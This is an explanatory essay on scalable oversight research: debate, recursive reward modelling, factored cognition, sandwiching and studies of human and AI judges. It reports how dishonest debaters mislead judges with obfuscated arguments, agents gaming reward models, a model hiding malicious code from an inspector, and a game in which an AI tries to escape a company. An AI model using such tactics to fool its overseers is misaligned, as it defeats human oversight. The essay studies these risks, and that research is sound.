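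Ought had hoped good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but the strategies they found tended to suit only this game. Even skilled judges made mistakes, so several people had to do each piece of work. The trees became very large again. One ran for more than two months and involved 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, but didn't reach an answer. Ought concluded it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

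These judges could see a lot at once by Christiano's standards. Their limit of 650 characters is about 110 words, almost three times the 38 words that Saunders matched to the "pretty unsafe" figure. Oversight that met the security limit would have to split the work into far smaller pieces, which would require even larger trees.

### One step of an argument at a time

Ought (2020) ran a simpler experiment next, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and made a claim about each that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. For each claim, one expert built an argument from smaller claims and short quotations, and another chose quotations to rebut it. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges rejected any step, the whole claim failed. The researchers, who now included Saunders, collected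 2,722 judgments.

The table shows their results with settings chosen to avoid accepting false claims:

| What the judges evaluated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

People who saw only the claims did no better than chance, so the judges did learn something from the arguments. But the researchers picked the settings after seeing the data. The best setting for the longest arguments gave great weight to whichever judge was most doubtful about a step. Two other reported settings were right only 55% and 59% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. The results also didn't show whether longer arguments were better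 than shorter ones, which matters because amplification depends on being able to add more levels.

Under this rule, even sound arguments are less likely to pass as they get longer. The longest arguments averaged 4.2 steps, and judges accepted 42% of the true claims, about what we would expect if each sound step had an 81% chance of passing. With 20 such steps, a true claim would pass less than 2% of the time. More judges or simpler steps could improve those odds, and Ought hoped that larger trees would allow simpler steps.

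Some of the mistakes resembled the ones Dai had predicted. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations sounded convincing because they mentioned "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that Ebert was describing immature adults, but the clues were scattered, and the opposing expert could quote only 200 characters. Praise could get lost in the same way when a paragraph made a film sound good but no single sentence did. Ought thought that rebuttals in the expert's own words would help, but it hadn't tried them.

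### From people to language models

Ought had used people mainly because machine learning wasn't yet good enough at open-ended reasoning. It had also tried training GPT-2, an early language model, to break down questions such as how many cells are in a tiny frog. The right first step is to find the volumes of the frog and of a cell, then divide the frog's volume by the cell's. The model's steps matched the human ones only 15% of the time.

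In June 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, which could do many tasks without special training. In an essay published by the OECD, Byun and Stuhlmüller described how Ought then built Elicit, an assistant that uses language models to help researchers search, summarize and understand scientific papers. Ought regarded Elicit as a form of factored cognition because it was designed around supervising the reasoning process, not the outcome. A model now handles the small pieces of work, and the researcher can read as much of the result as they like.

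## What do debate and recursive reward modelling ask of the overseer?

Ought's judges had to choose between the arguments of two experts who knew more than they did, one honest and one trying to mislead them. Replacing the experts with AI systems gives something close to *debate*, a training method that *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed. Two systems argue in front of a human, who only has to decide which one gave the most true and useful information.

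### One line of argument

A debate starts with a question and an answer from each system. The systems take turns making a limited number of short statements, and then the human picks the winner. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveler might not have thought of the passport or known about the faster service, but can judge the last point. The debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali, and a debater who changes their answer to Hawaii partway through loses.

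Following a single line of argument can save a lot of work. Suppose an assistant claims that the family should move its pension, and the claim depends on 1,000 basic facts all being true. The claim rests on ten main points, each main point on ten smaller points, and each smaller point on ten facts. A second system challenges the claim by picking a main point that it thinks is false, then a smaller point under it, then a fact under that. The account keeper checks only this fact, such as whether the new provider charges 0.9% a year, and the challenger wins if the fact is wrong.

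To check everything, the account keeper would have to look up 1,000 facts and confirm 111 times that ten statements support the one above them. The debate requires looking up only one fact and making three such confirmations. If the claim is false, every layer contains a false statement, and a challenger that can find these errors can lead the account keeper to a false fact. If all the facts are true, every path ends at a true one and the challenger loses. The account keeper can therefore check just one fact, as long as the challenger is good at finding errors.

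Irving and colleagues' central claim was that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, two well-matched systems that train against each other should both learn to be honest. People wouldn't have to judge every debate, because a reward model could learn to predict most of their verdicts. After training, the system can answer questions without debating.

### A judge who never gets it wrong

To show how far debate might extend a judge's reach, Irving and colleagues compared it to classes of problems in computer science. A judge working alone can settle questions that are quick to answer. If one system proposes answers, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are quick to check. If two systems argue back and forth, the judge can settle any question in a much larger class called PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory,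 even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. ("Reasonable" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The same limit applies to the length of the debate.)

For example, suppose Alice says there are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. She also has to say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and so on. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime and whether Alice's counts add up.

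The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge always gets the final check right. Irving and colleagues said the comparison was only an analogy. They wrote that whether people are good enough judges was an empirical question.

Under the same assumptions, the judge needs to read surprisingly little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, considered a debater who writes out every step of a calculation and an opponent who points to a step that doesn't follow. The judge reads the location of that step, its result and its two inputs. For a calculation with *m* steps, the number of bits to read is at most:

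log₂(*m*) + 3

For a computation of a million steps, the overseer has to check about 23 bits. It is encouraging that so little oversight is needed, but checking a few bits against a rule is much easier than interpreting a clause in a pension contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debates between real language models need so little checking, and what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited.

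Human judges have other weaknesses. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear, so that no argument could change a false belief they already held. A debate about a long mathematical proof might end with a step full of terms the judge has never seen. If a debate has 100 statements and the judge can keep only three in mind, they might misjudge the whole even though they could check each step. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, which a single line of argument doesn't easily capture. Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges, choosing better ones or training them.

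### Six pixels of a digit

The researchers' one formal experiment used a program as the judge. They trained it to recognize handwritten digits from six random pixels of the writing, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters saw the whole image. One named the correct digit, the other named a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The judge picked whichever of the two digits looked more likely, and the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2% of the time on random pixels, and the honest debater won 85.2% of the debates.

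Much of this gain depended on making the liar commit to one digit in advance. Without that commitment, the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit, and the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. These figures are also easier to compare with the originals, because the judge again chose among all ten digits.

The rules about evidence mattered too. Debaters could reveal only pixels that contained writing, and the successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing blank paper where part of the 8 should be, but the rules didn't allow it. A debate about a pension might have the same problem if debaters could quote the contract but couldn't show that it lacked a guarantee.

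The experiment shows that choosing evidence competitively can help a weak judge, but not that honesty would win with a human judge or in an argument in words. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, and they planned their moves by testing them on the judge.

### Helpers that help to judge

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a different way to help the overseer, called *recursive reward modelling*. Agents trained with a reward model on easier tasks help the overseer evaluate agents that do harder ones.

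For instance, a person would need a long time to judge a novel written by an AI. They could first train agents to summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, which are easier tasks to judge, and then judge the novel with the agents' help. Leike and colleagues described the method as a form of amplification, but here the person uses the help to evaluate finished work. In the 2018 amplification experiments, the helpers' answers were used to produce the answer.

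This assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. One example is planning a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. Finding such a route can take a computer an extremely long time, but anyone can check a proposed route by ticking off the towns.

The premise fails for many yes-or-no questions, as Leike and colleagues acknowledged. If an assistant says that a pension provider will still be solvent in 30 years, the account keeper has to do as much work to check that answer as to answer the question without help. Leike and colleagues thought the premise would hold if the user also asked for an explanation, because judging an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one. That is often true, but a long, persuasive explanation can still be wrong.

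The person also has to know what to check. Leike and colleagues warned that if the evaluation leaves out some aspect of the work, the new agent might change that aspect in any way that raises its score. In the novel example, the helpers wouldn't notice that the AI had copied its book, because nobody asked them to check for plagiarism. To reduce this risk, they suggested having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what the first had missed.

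The proposal for recursive reward modelling left open whether errors would accumulate. If each new agent were 95% as reliable as the one that helped train it, the tenth would be about 60% as reliable as a perfect one. Small mistakes might instead cancel out, for example if several agents checked one another, but nobody had shown that they would.

### What each method leaves to the human

Both methods give the overseer less to read and more help in reading it. They differ in what is left for the overseer to do:

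| | Debate | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Follow one line of argument to its end | Read several helpers' reports and combine them into a verdict |
| Competence | Judge small steps in an unfamiliar subject and resist persuasive nonsense | Know which aspects of the work matter and when to trust the helpers |
| Pace | Judge a sample of debates while a model predicts the other verdicts | Judge a sample of the work while a reward model scores the rest |
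| Presence | Needed during training; the finished system can answer without a debate | Needed while each new agent trains |

Neither method works well with an overseer who has stopped paying attention. A tired judge who always sides with the more confident debater will teach both debaters to sound confident. In recursive reward modelling, as in amplification, such an overseer's mistakes could also affect the helpers the overseer relies on next. Debate has one advantage here, since the losing side has a reason to point out what the judge has missed.

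Recursive reward modelling explains more clearly than debate why people must stay involved. As with the Pong agents, training goes wrong when nobody updates the reward model. In one Atari game that Leike and colleagues cited, an agent's score from such a model kept rising while its real score plummeted. The person therefore keeps giving feedback, but does a smaller and smaller share of the evaluation. Leike and colleagues compared the arrangement to a company whose chief executive relies on layers of managers to judge everyone's work, which leaves the executive with less to read than the managers but more people to trust.

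### Are people good enough?

In February 2019, a month after Shah's essay on human-AI interaction, Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that alignment researchers should study the people who would do the judging. AI systems couldn't yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters too, to test the human part of the method without waiting for the technology. They also announced that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists.

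Irving and Askell suspected that debate would have a threshold for how good judges need to be. Above it, debate would correct judges' biases and extend their reasoning, but below it, a debater would do better by exploiting those biases, and debate would make the answers worse. Majority voting has a similar threshold. If nine people judge independently, the majority is right about 73% of the time when each person is right 60% of the time, but only about 27% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Irving and Askell didn't know which side of the threshold people were on, and they cautioned that it might vary from question to question or not exist.

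Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", like the amateur "superforecasters" who had predicted world events better than many professionals. Some of the forecasters' skill came from methods that others could learn, and even brief training improved predictions a year or two later. But forecasts can eventually be checked against events, whereas debate is meant for questions that have no other reliable source of answers. Researchers can test judges only on questions with known answers, and then have to hope that the judges' skill carries over to the rest. So one of the main questions Irving and Askell listed was whether judging ability transfers from one subject to another.

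"AI Safety via Debate" describes informal trials that showed how easily an experiment could mislead. In one game, two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won. But a judge could ruin the game by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, because people find it hard to invent details that quickly, while an AI system might not.

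In another trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who sided with the one who was lying. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert didn't realize this, so the mistake went uncorrected. A debate can therefore fail even when the judge is attentive and the honest side has the better case, because neither knows what the other is thinking. In the next debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout. Larger experiments followed, including one reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

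### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano also ran debates between people, many of them about physics problems, and described the results in 2020 in *Debate update*. Dishonest debaters first won by being evasive or ambiguous. The researchers stopped much of this by changing the rules. For example, a debater could question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made a statement, which didn't know how the debate had gone since. An opponent who had changed their story would then contradict the copy. (With human debaters, the "copy" had to be simulated.)

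The researchers had no such remedy for *obfuscated arguments*. These are long arguments with a few errors that neither debater can locate, even though both know the conclusion is wrong. In the pension example, suppose one of the 1,000 facts is false and neither system knows which. The challenger can only guess at each layer, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending at the false fact. Otherwise, the account keeper looks up a true fact and sides with the liar. A 95% chance of finding the error would take about 3,000 debates, which is more work than checking every fact once.

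The account keeper can't believe every challenger who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest challenger can say the same about a sound argument. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the account keeper sees a complicated argument, one debater who trusts it, another who doesn't, and a fact that checks out.

Barnes and Christiano gave a simple example using prime numbers. A quick test can show that a very large number has factors without finding any. A liar can deny this by picking a number *X* and claiming that there are no factors below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but would have to factor the number to know which, and that may be practically impossible. They didn't think this example would cause trouble in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust such arguments. The physics arguments worried them more because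 dishonest ones looked like honest ones. A debater could build one by repeatedly choosing a plausible smaller claim that had about an even chance of being true if the main answer was false. After enough of these, some of the claims would probably be false and would support the wrong conclusion, but the debater wouldn't know which ones.

Honest arguments were also long. Barnes and Christiano gave examples that already had 20 or 30 parts with less than half of the argument written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest points, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. An expert may know the answer from years of experience but be unable to prove it in steps a layperson can check.

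They concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to overturn it. They thought that many important decisions couldn't be justified that way and that amplification probably had the same limitation. A more careful overseer would not solve this problem, because the account keeper in the example already makes no mistakes.

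### Putting a probability on every claim

The debaters could avoid the problem by writing out the whole argument in steps that people can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explained that the written-out argument may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried changing the challenger's job instead. One system, the *prover*, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the *estimator*, only has to estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, rather than find the false one. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute and states whether it is too high or too low. The two repeat this process on that smaller claim until they reach one that a human can judge.

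Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says that the estimate is too low. If its reward is the difference between the truth (1 or 0) and the estimate, it can expect to earn:

0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0

The prover also gains nothing on average by saying that the estimate is too high. It can gain only if it knows something that the estimator doesn't, so it no longer benefits from hiding the flaw from itself.

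The drawback is that an estimator can defeat a sound argument by expressing slight doubt about many of its parts, so the protocol works only for arguments that can withstand some doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues called this condition *stability*. If each smaller claim changes from true to false, or the reverse, with a probability of at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most *ρ* × *ε*. A smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion depends on the majority, *ρ* is 4. If a conclusion needs all of ten facts to be true, *ρ* is 10.

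An honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller claim it raises, and the human must judge the last one correctly. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover. In the proof, the extra power needed grows eightfold with each additional claim in a step, so the prover can't divide its argument into many pieces at once. If an argument is unstable, a suitable estimator can still beat a dishonest prover on average, so the method fails by rejecting good arguments rather than accepting bad ones. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, an error that three of the authors found and corrected.

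Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The challenger either wins by showing that the prover's argument is too fragile, or picks one of its smaller claims at random to examine. Suppose the prover says that two thirds of the published papers support a claim that needs a majority. If there is no majority, at least a quarter of the papers the prover counted as support must have been counted wrongly, so a random pick has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing the lie. If the prover claims only 50 papers out of 99, one wrongly counted paper could overturn the result, and the challenger might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, the prover loses for making such a fragile argument.

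The method's guarantee also holds for each question, rather than only on average as in prover-estimator debate. With *d* layers, each debate has a chance of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ of catching a lie. For three layers of 99 papers with *ρ* at 4, this minimum is 1 in 64, even though the bottom layer has almost a million papers. For the pension claim, with *ρ* at 10, the minimum is 1 in 1,000. That is no better than checking one of the 1,000 facts at random, because the claim needs every fact to be true.

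Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. To do better, researchers would have to use something about how people reach their judgments.

### When the judge is sometimes wrong

These proofs still assume that the human gets the final question right. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) examined how occasional wrong verdicts affect a system's training. In ordinary learning from labels, a good method's error rate eventually comes close to the share of wrong labels. Wrong verdicts can do much more damage when a system learns from debates. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems that a system could learn with only *d* mistakes if every verdict was correct, but on which *k* wrong verdicts could force a number of mistakes proportional to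 *d* × *k*. With *d* at 10, ten wrong verdicts could cause on the order of 100 mistakes. These are worst cases, so they don't tell us how much damage an ordinary tired judge would do, but they do mean that designers can't assume a judge who is right 99% of the time will produce a system that is also right 99% of the time.

Lechner and colleagues also questioned whether debaters should always be opponents. They found problems that two systems could never learn by arguing against each other but could learn with a fixed number of mistakes if they chose their arguments together to get the most informative verdicts. Earlier theory mostly covered who would win when both debaters already knew how the judge decided, but in training they have to learn this from the verdicts.

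Debaters may learn the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reported that, with AI models as judges, persuading the judge of the right solution seemed considerably harder to learn than exploiting its blind spots. That result is evidence against the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for those judges and tasks.

One response is to include the human's mistakes in the calculation from the start. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) does this for a person questioning a single model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. Both rates have to be measured for each use. Before the guarantees could apply to the family's savings, for example, someone would have to measure how often an account keeper misreads a pension contract.

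## Do people judge better with AI help?

To test whether AI help makes people better judges, researchers need to know the right answers, but the help matters most on questions that nobody can answer reliably. Similarly, someone has to know what pension contracts mean to find out how often an account keeper misreads them.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used *scalable oversight* to mean making good use of limited human time, and assumed that a person who looked for long enough could tell good behavior from bad. By 2022, researchers were using the term for a harder problem, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* as overseeing AI that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Extra hours would solve the 2016 problem but not necessarily the 2022 one. Google DeepMind researchers now call the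 harder problem *amplified oversight*. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) explained in *Human-AI Complementarity* that "scalable oversight" can also mean keeping up with a large number of outputs.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, a way to study the problem before such systems exist. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or from anything the experts have written. The experts check the result only at the end.

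Cotra's example was to test whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or looking anything up. The model has read far more medical research than any doctor, but also a great deal of outdated and mistaken material. These people would be in roughly the same position as anyone overseeing a system more capable than any human. They could use the system in many ways, but they could never be sure that an answer was right. In the experiment, though, doctors can catch the mistakes before any patient acts on them, and the researchers can try again with a better method.

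### Ten people and an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, with answer keys in place of experts. One test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, which asks about stories of about 5,000 words. It had a five-minute limit so that nobody could read the whole story. Five people took each test. They answered 100 questions while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes, and then another 100 on their own.

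| Average accuracy | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did much better than people or the model did alone. Some asked it about each possible answer in a separate conversation to check whether its responses were consistent. But each score comes from only four people. The researchers left out one person per test who had done extremely well without help, since sandwiching needs participants who lack the skill. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, which real overseers could not expect. The model also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. On MMLU, the answers that the assisted group gave with 99% confidence, its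 highest level, were right only 81% of the time.

Three years later, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Confirmation bias* and offered a less encouraging explanation. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but Recchia and colleagues suspected that people had mostly answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

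A rough calculation (not theirs) shows how far that strategy could go. Suppose people either know an answer or guess among the four options. To score 57.2% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they copy the model on all the others, and it is right 57.2% of the time there too, the team's accuracy is:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756

The real figure was 75.4%. The close match is probably partly luck, but it means that a team can beat both its members by 18 points without anyone evaluating an argument. This advantage depends on people knowing things that the model doesn't, so it shrinks as models improve.

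Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, in which people knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. In the first, 192 people without specialist knowledge discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. In the second, people checked the model's long answers by searching online, and one group also had the model's advice on how to check them. They found no overall advantage for either kind of help, though reading both sides improved accuracy when the model was wrong. After searching online, people became more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong, so doing more research is not a reliable sign of better oversight.

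### Debates in front of people

In a debate, the model faces an opponent who has a reason to expose its mistakes to the judge. But *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) recounts that early debates about QuALITY stories often failed to make judges more accurate than simpler methods did.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results by hiding the stories from the judges. Two AI debaters could read the story and quote from it, software confirmed that the quotations were real, and the judge chose between two answers. In a comparison setup called *consultancy*, other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

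| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Earlier research had found that people who could read the stories scored about 89%, so debate nearly made up for not seeing them. The human judges also had a fair idea of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident in their answers to 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were correct. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

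The set-up favored debate because the judges lacked information rather than ability, and the debaters could supply it in quotations that nobody could fake. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that without verified quotations, a liar could invent a different story. An account keeper who hasn't read a pension contract is in much the same position as these judges, because debaters on each side can quote the relevant clause. However, quotations can't settle whether the provider will still be solvent in 30 years.

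In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported a test with no hidden text. Its 507 participants judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules). The researchers made sure that about half of the participants started with the wrong general belief about their topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

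The improvement is statistically significant, but people still judged fairly poorly. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. With so few people, 57.6% accuracy is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. The gap between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

Combining several judges' answers helped more. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time after the debates, and votes weighted by each judge's confidence were right 65.3% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confidence again helped predict accuracy. Answers given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of answers were given with that much confidence.

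### Language models in the judge's place

Experiments with people are slow. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study spent more than a thousand hours on it. Many researchers therefore use a weaker language model as the judge. Such experiments can show whether a method helps a judge with less knowledge than the debaters, but not whether people have the patience or skepticism that the method requires.

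*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reported the largest early comparison, using nine sets of questions that included mathematics, science and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but the researchers noted that consultancy is probably easy to beat, since the adviser is wrong half the time. When the debaters had no hidden text to quote, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

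Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, as a real assistant would. The judge was then as likely to believe the adviser when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. In debates, judges were better at rejecting wrong choices. They suspected that their judges had learned to answer questions rather than weigh arguments, and suggested testing human judges too.

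The October 2026 experiments included both human and model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers concluded that debate is a promising way for people to supervise AI, but were more doubtful about using weaker models as supervisors.

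The paper's title is slightly misleading about who judged better. Even after its accuracy declined, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people were after a debate. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers deliberately included many people with mistaken beliefs. Still, people may have gained more from debate partly because they had more to learn.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system pulls ahead. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. From the results they calculated Elo ratings, like those in chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is:

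*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the two ratings are equal, and a 9% chance when Houdini's is 400 points higher. These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, the researchers used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. In their model, skill at a game stays flat until a system is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once the system can't play any better.

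In the debates, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. But when one model hid malicious code in a program and another inspected it, extra capability helped the model hiding the code more than the inspector.

Engels and colleagues also modeled a chain in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, much as Christiano had imagined in 2014. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill, the Guard has a 600-point head start in the game, and the final system is 400 points more capable than the first Guard. Overseeing it directly works 76% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step works 91% of the time, and both succeed 83% of the time. With four equal steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 80%. Without the head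 start, direct oversight works 9% of the time and a two-step chain only 6%, so a chain helps only when the overseer already has an advantage in the game.

With the best number of steps and a general gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Guard succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding malicious code | 10.0% |
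| War game in which an AI tries to escape from a company | 9.4% |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites this result as showing that debate had the highest success rate, at 51.7%. A judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, so that rate is barely better than guessing. In the other games, a Guard playing at random would almost never win. The rates fell further as the overseen system got stronger.

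These are rough estimates. The researchers told the models to misbehave instead of studying models that had learned to misbehave, and they treated each step of the chain as independent. No people took part, so we can't tell from the results how much worse a chain would do with a bored human at the start.

### Sending people the questions AI finds hard

If an AI is usually a better judge than people, and its confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy, developers can send people only the cases where its confidence is low. Jain and colleagues tested this by having raters mark 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models as accurate or inaccurate. Their AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. They measured its confidence by the share of those judgments that agreed.

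The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Using the human verdict for just those sentences improves the total by:

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

This brought accuracy to 89.3%, better than either people or the AI alone. When people also saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, combined accuracy rose to 91.3%.

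Some of that last improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, experienced raters working without help brought the combined figure to 90.3%. The researchers also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they reported results on, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

This division of labor greatly reduces the work of oversight, since people check only 15% of the sentences. But it relies on the AI to flag its own mistakes. The published percentages imply that the AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and that roughly 125 of those were among the 1,638 it was confident about, which nobody would check.

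A broader follow-up suggests that the gains may not extend to many other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) combined the judgments of more than 420 people with those of GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long documents, factual claims and signs of deception. The researchers set aside one group of questions because the AI already got 98.3% of them right. On the rest, the AI scored 68.9%, the majority vote of people scored 49.9%, and the best combination of the two scored 69.3%. The study was too small to show that the 0.4-point gain over the AI alone was real.

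People had little to add on most of these questions. They were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of them, so even choosing perfectly between the two would have given 77.8% accuracy. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to when it needed help, and on the deception questions it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. People could still help on those questions. They slightly outperformed the AI on one of the three deception tests, 83.3% to 81.7%, and were better at noticing social manipulation, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats.

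Xu and colleagues also tried something like one round of amplification. The AI divided its least certain questions into parts, sent the parts it was unsure about to people, and assembled the final answer. On the long stories, accuracy was 25 points higher than when people worked alone, but on graduate-level science questions it was 41.7 points lower. The whole test had only 122 questions, so both differences are based on few answers.

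Dividing up the questions made no difference on deception, because nobody asked the human raters whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be deceptive, the model divided up the gardening advice. Leike and colleagues had warned of this danger in recursive reward modelling, where helpers may leave out an important aspect of the work.

### Help that discourages checking

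Help can also make people less careful. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warned that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having them. Jain and colleagues measured this using sentences the AI was unsure about, showing different parts of the AI's work to separate groups of raters. The table shows how often individual raters were right.

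| What the raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters most when the AI was right and harmed their accuracy most when it was wrong, despite several warnings that it could be mistaken. On average, it made no significant difference. Of the nine kinds of help, only search results with quotations significantly improved accuracy overall. These gave raters evidence but left them to reach their own conclusions. Raters who saw two opposing write-ups, as in a short debate, did about as well as those with no help. The write-ups were twice as long as the next longest kind of help, and raters may have ignored them.

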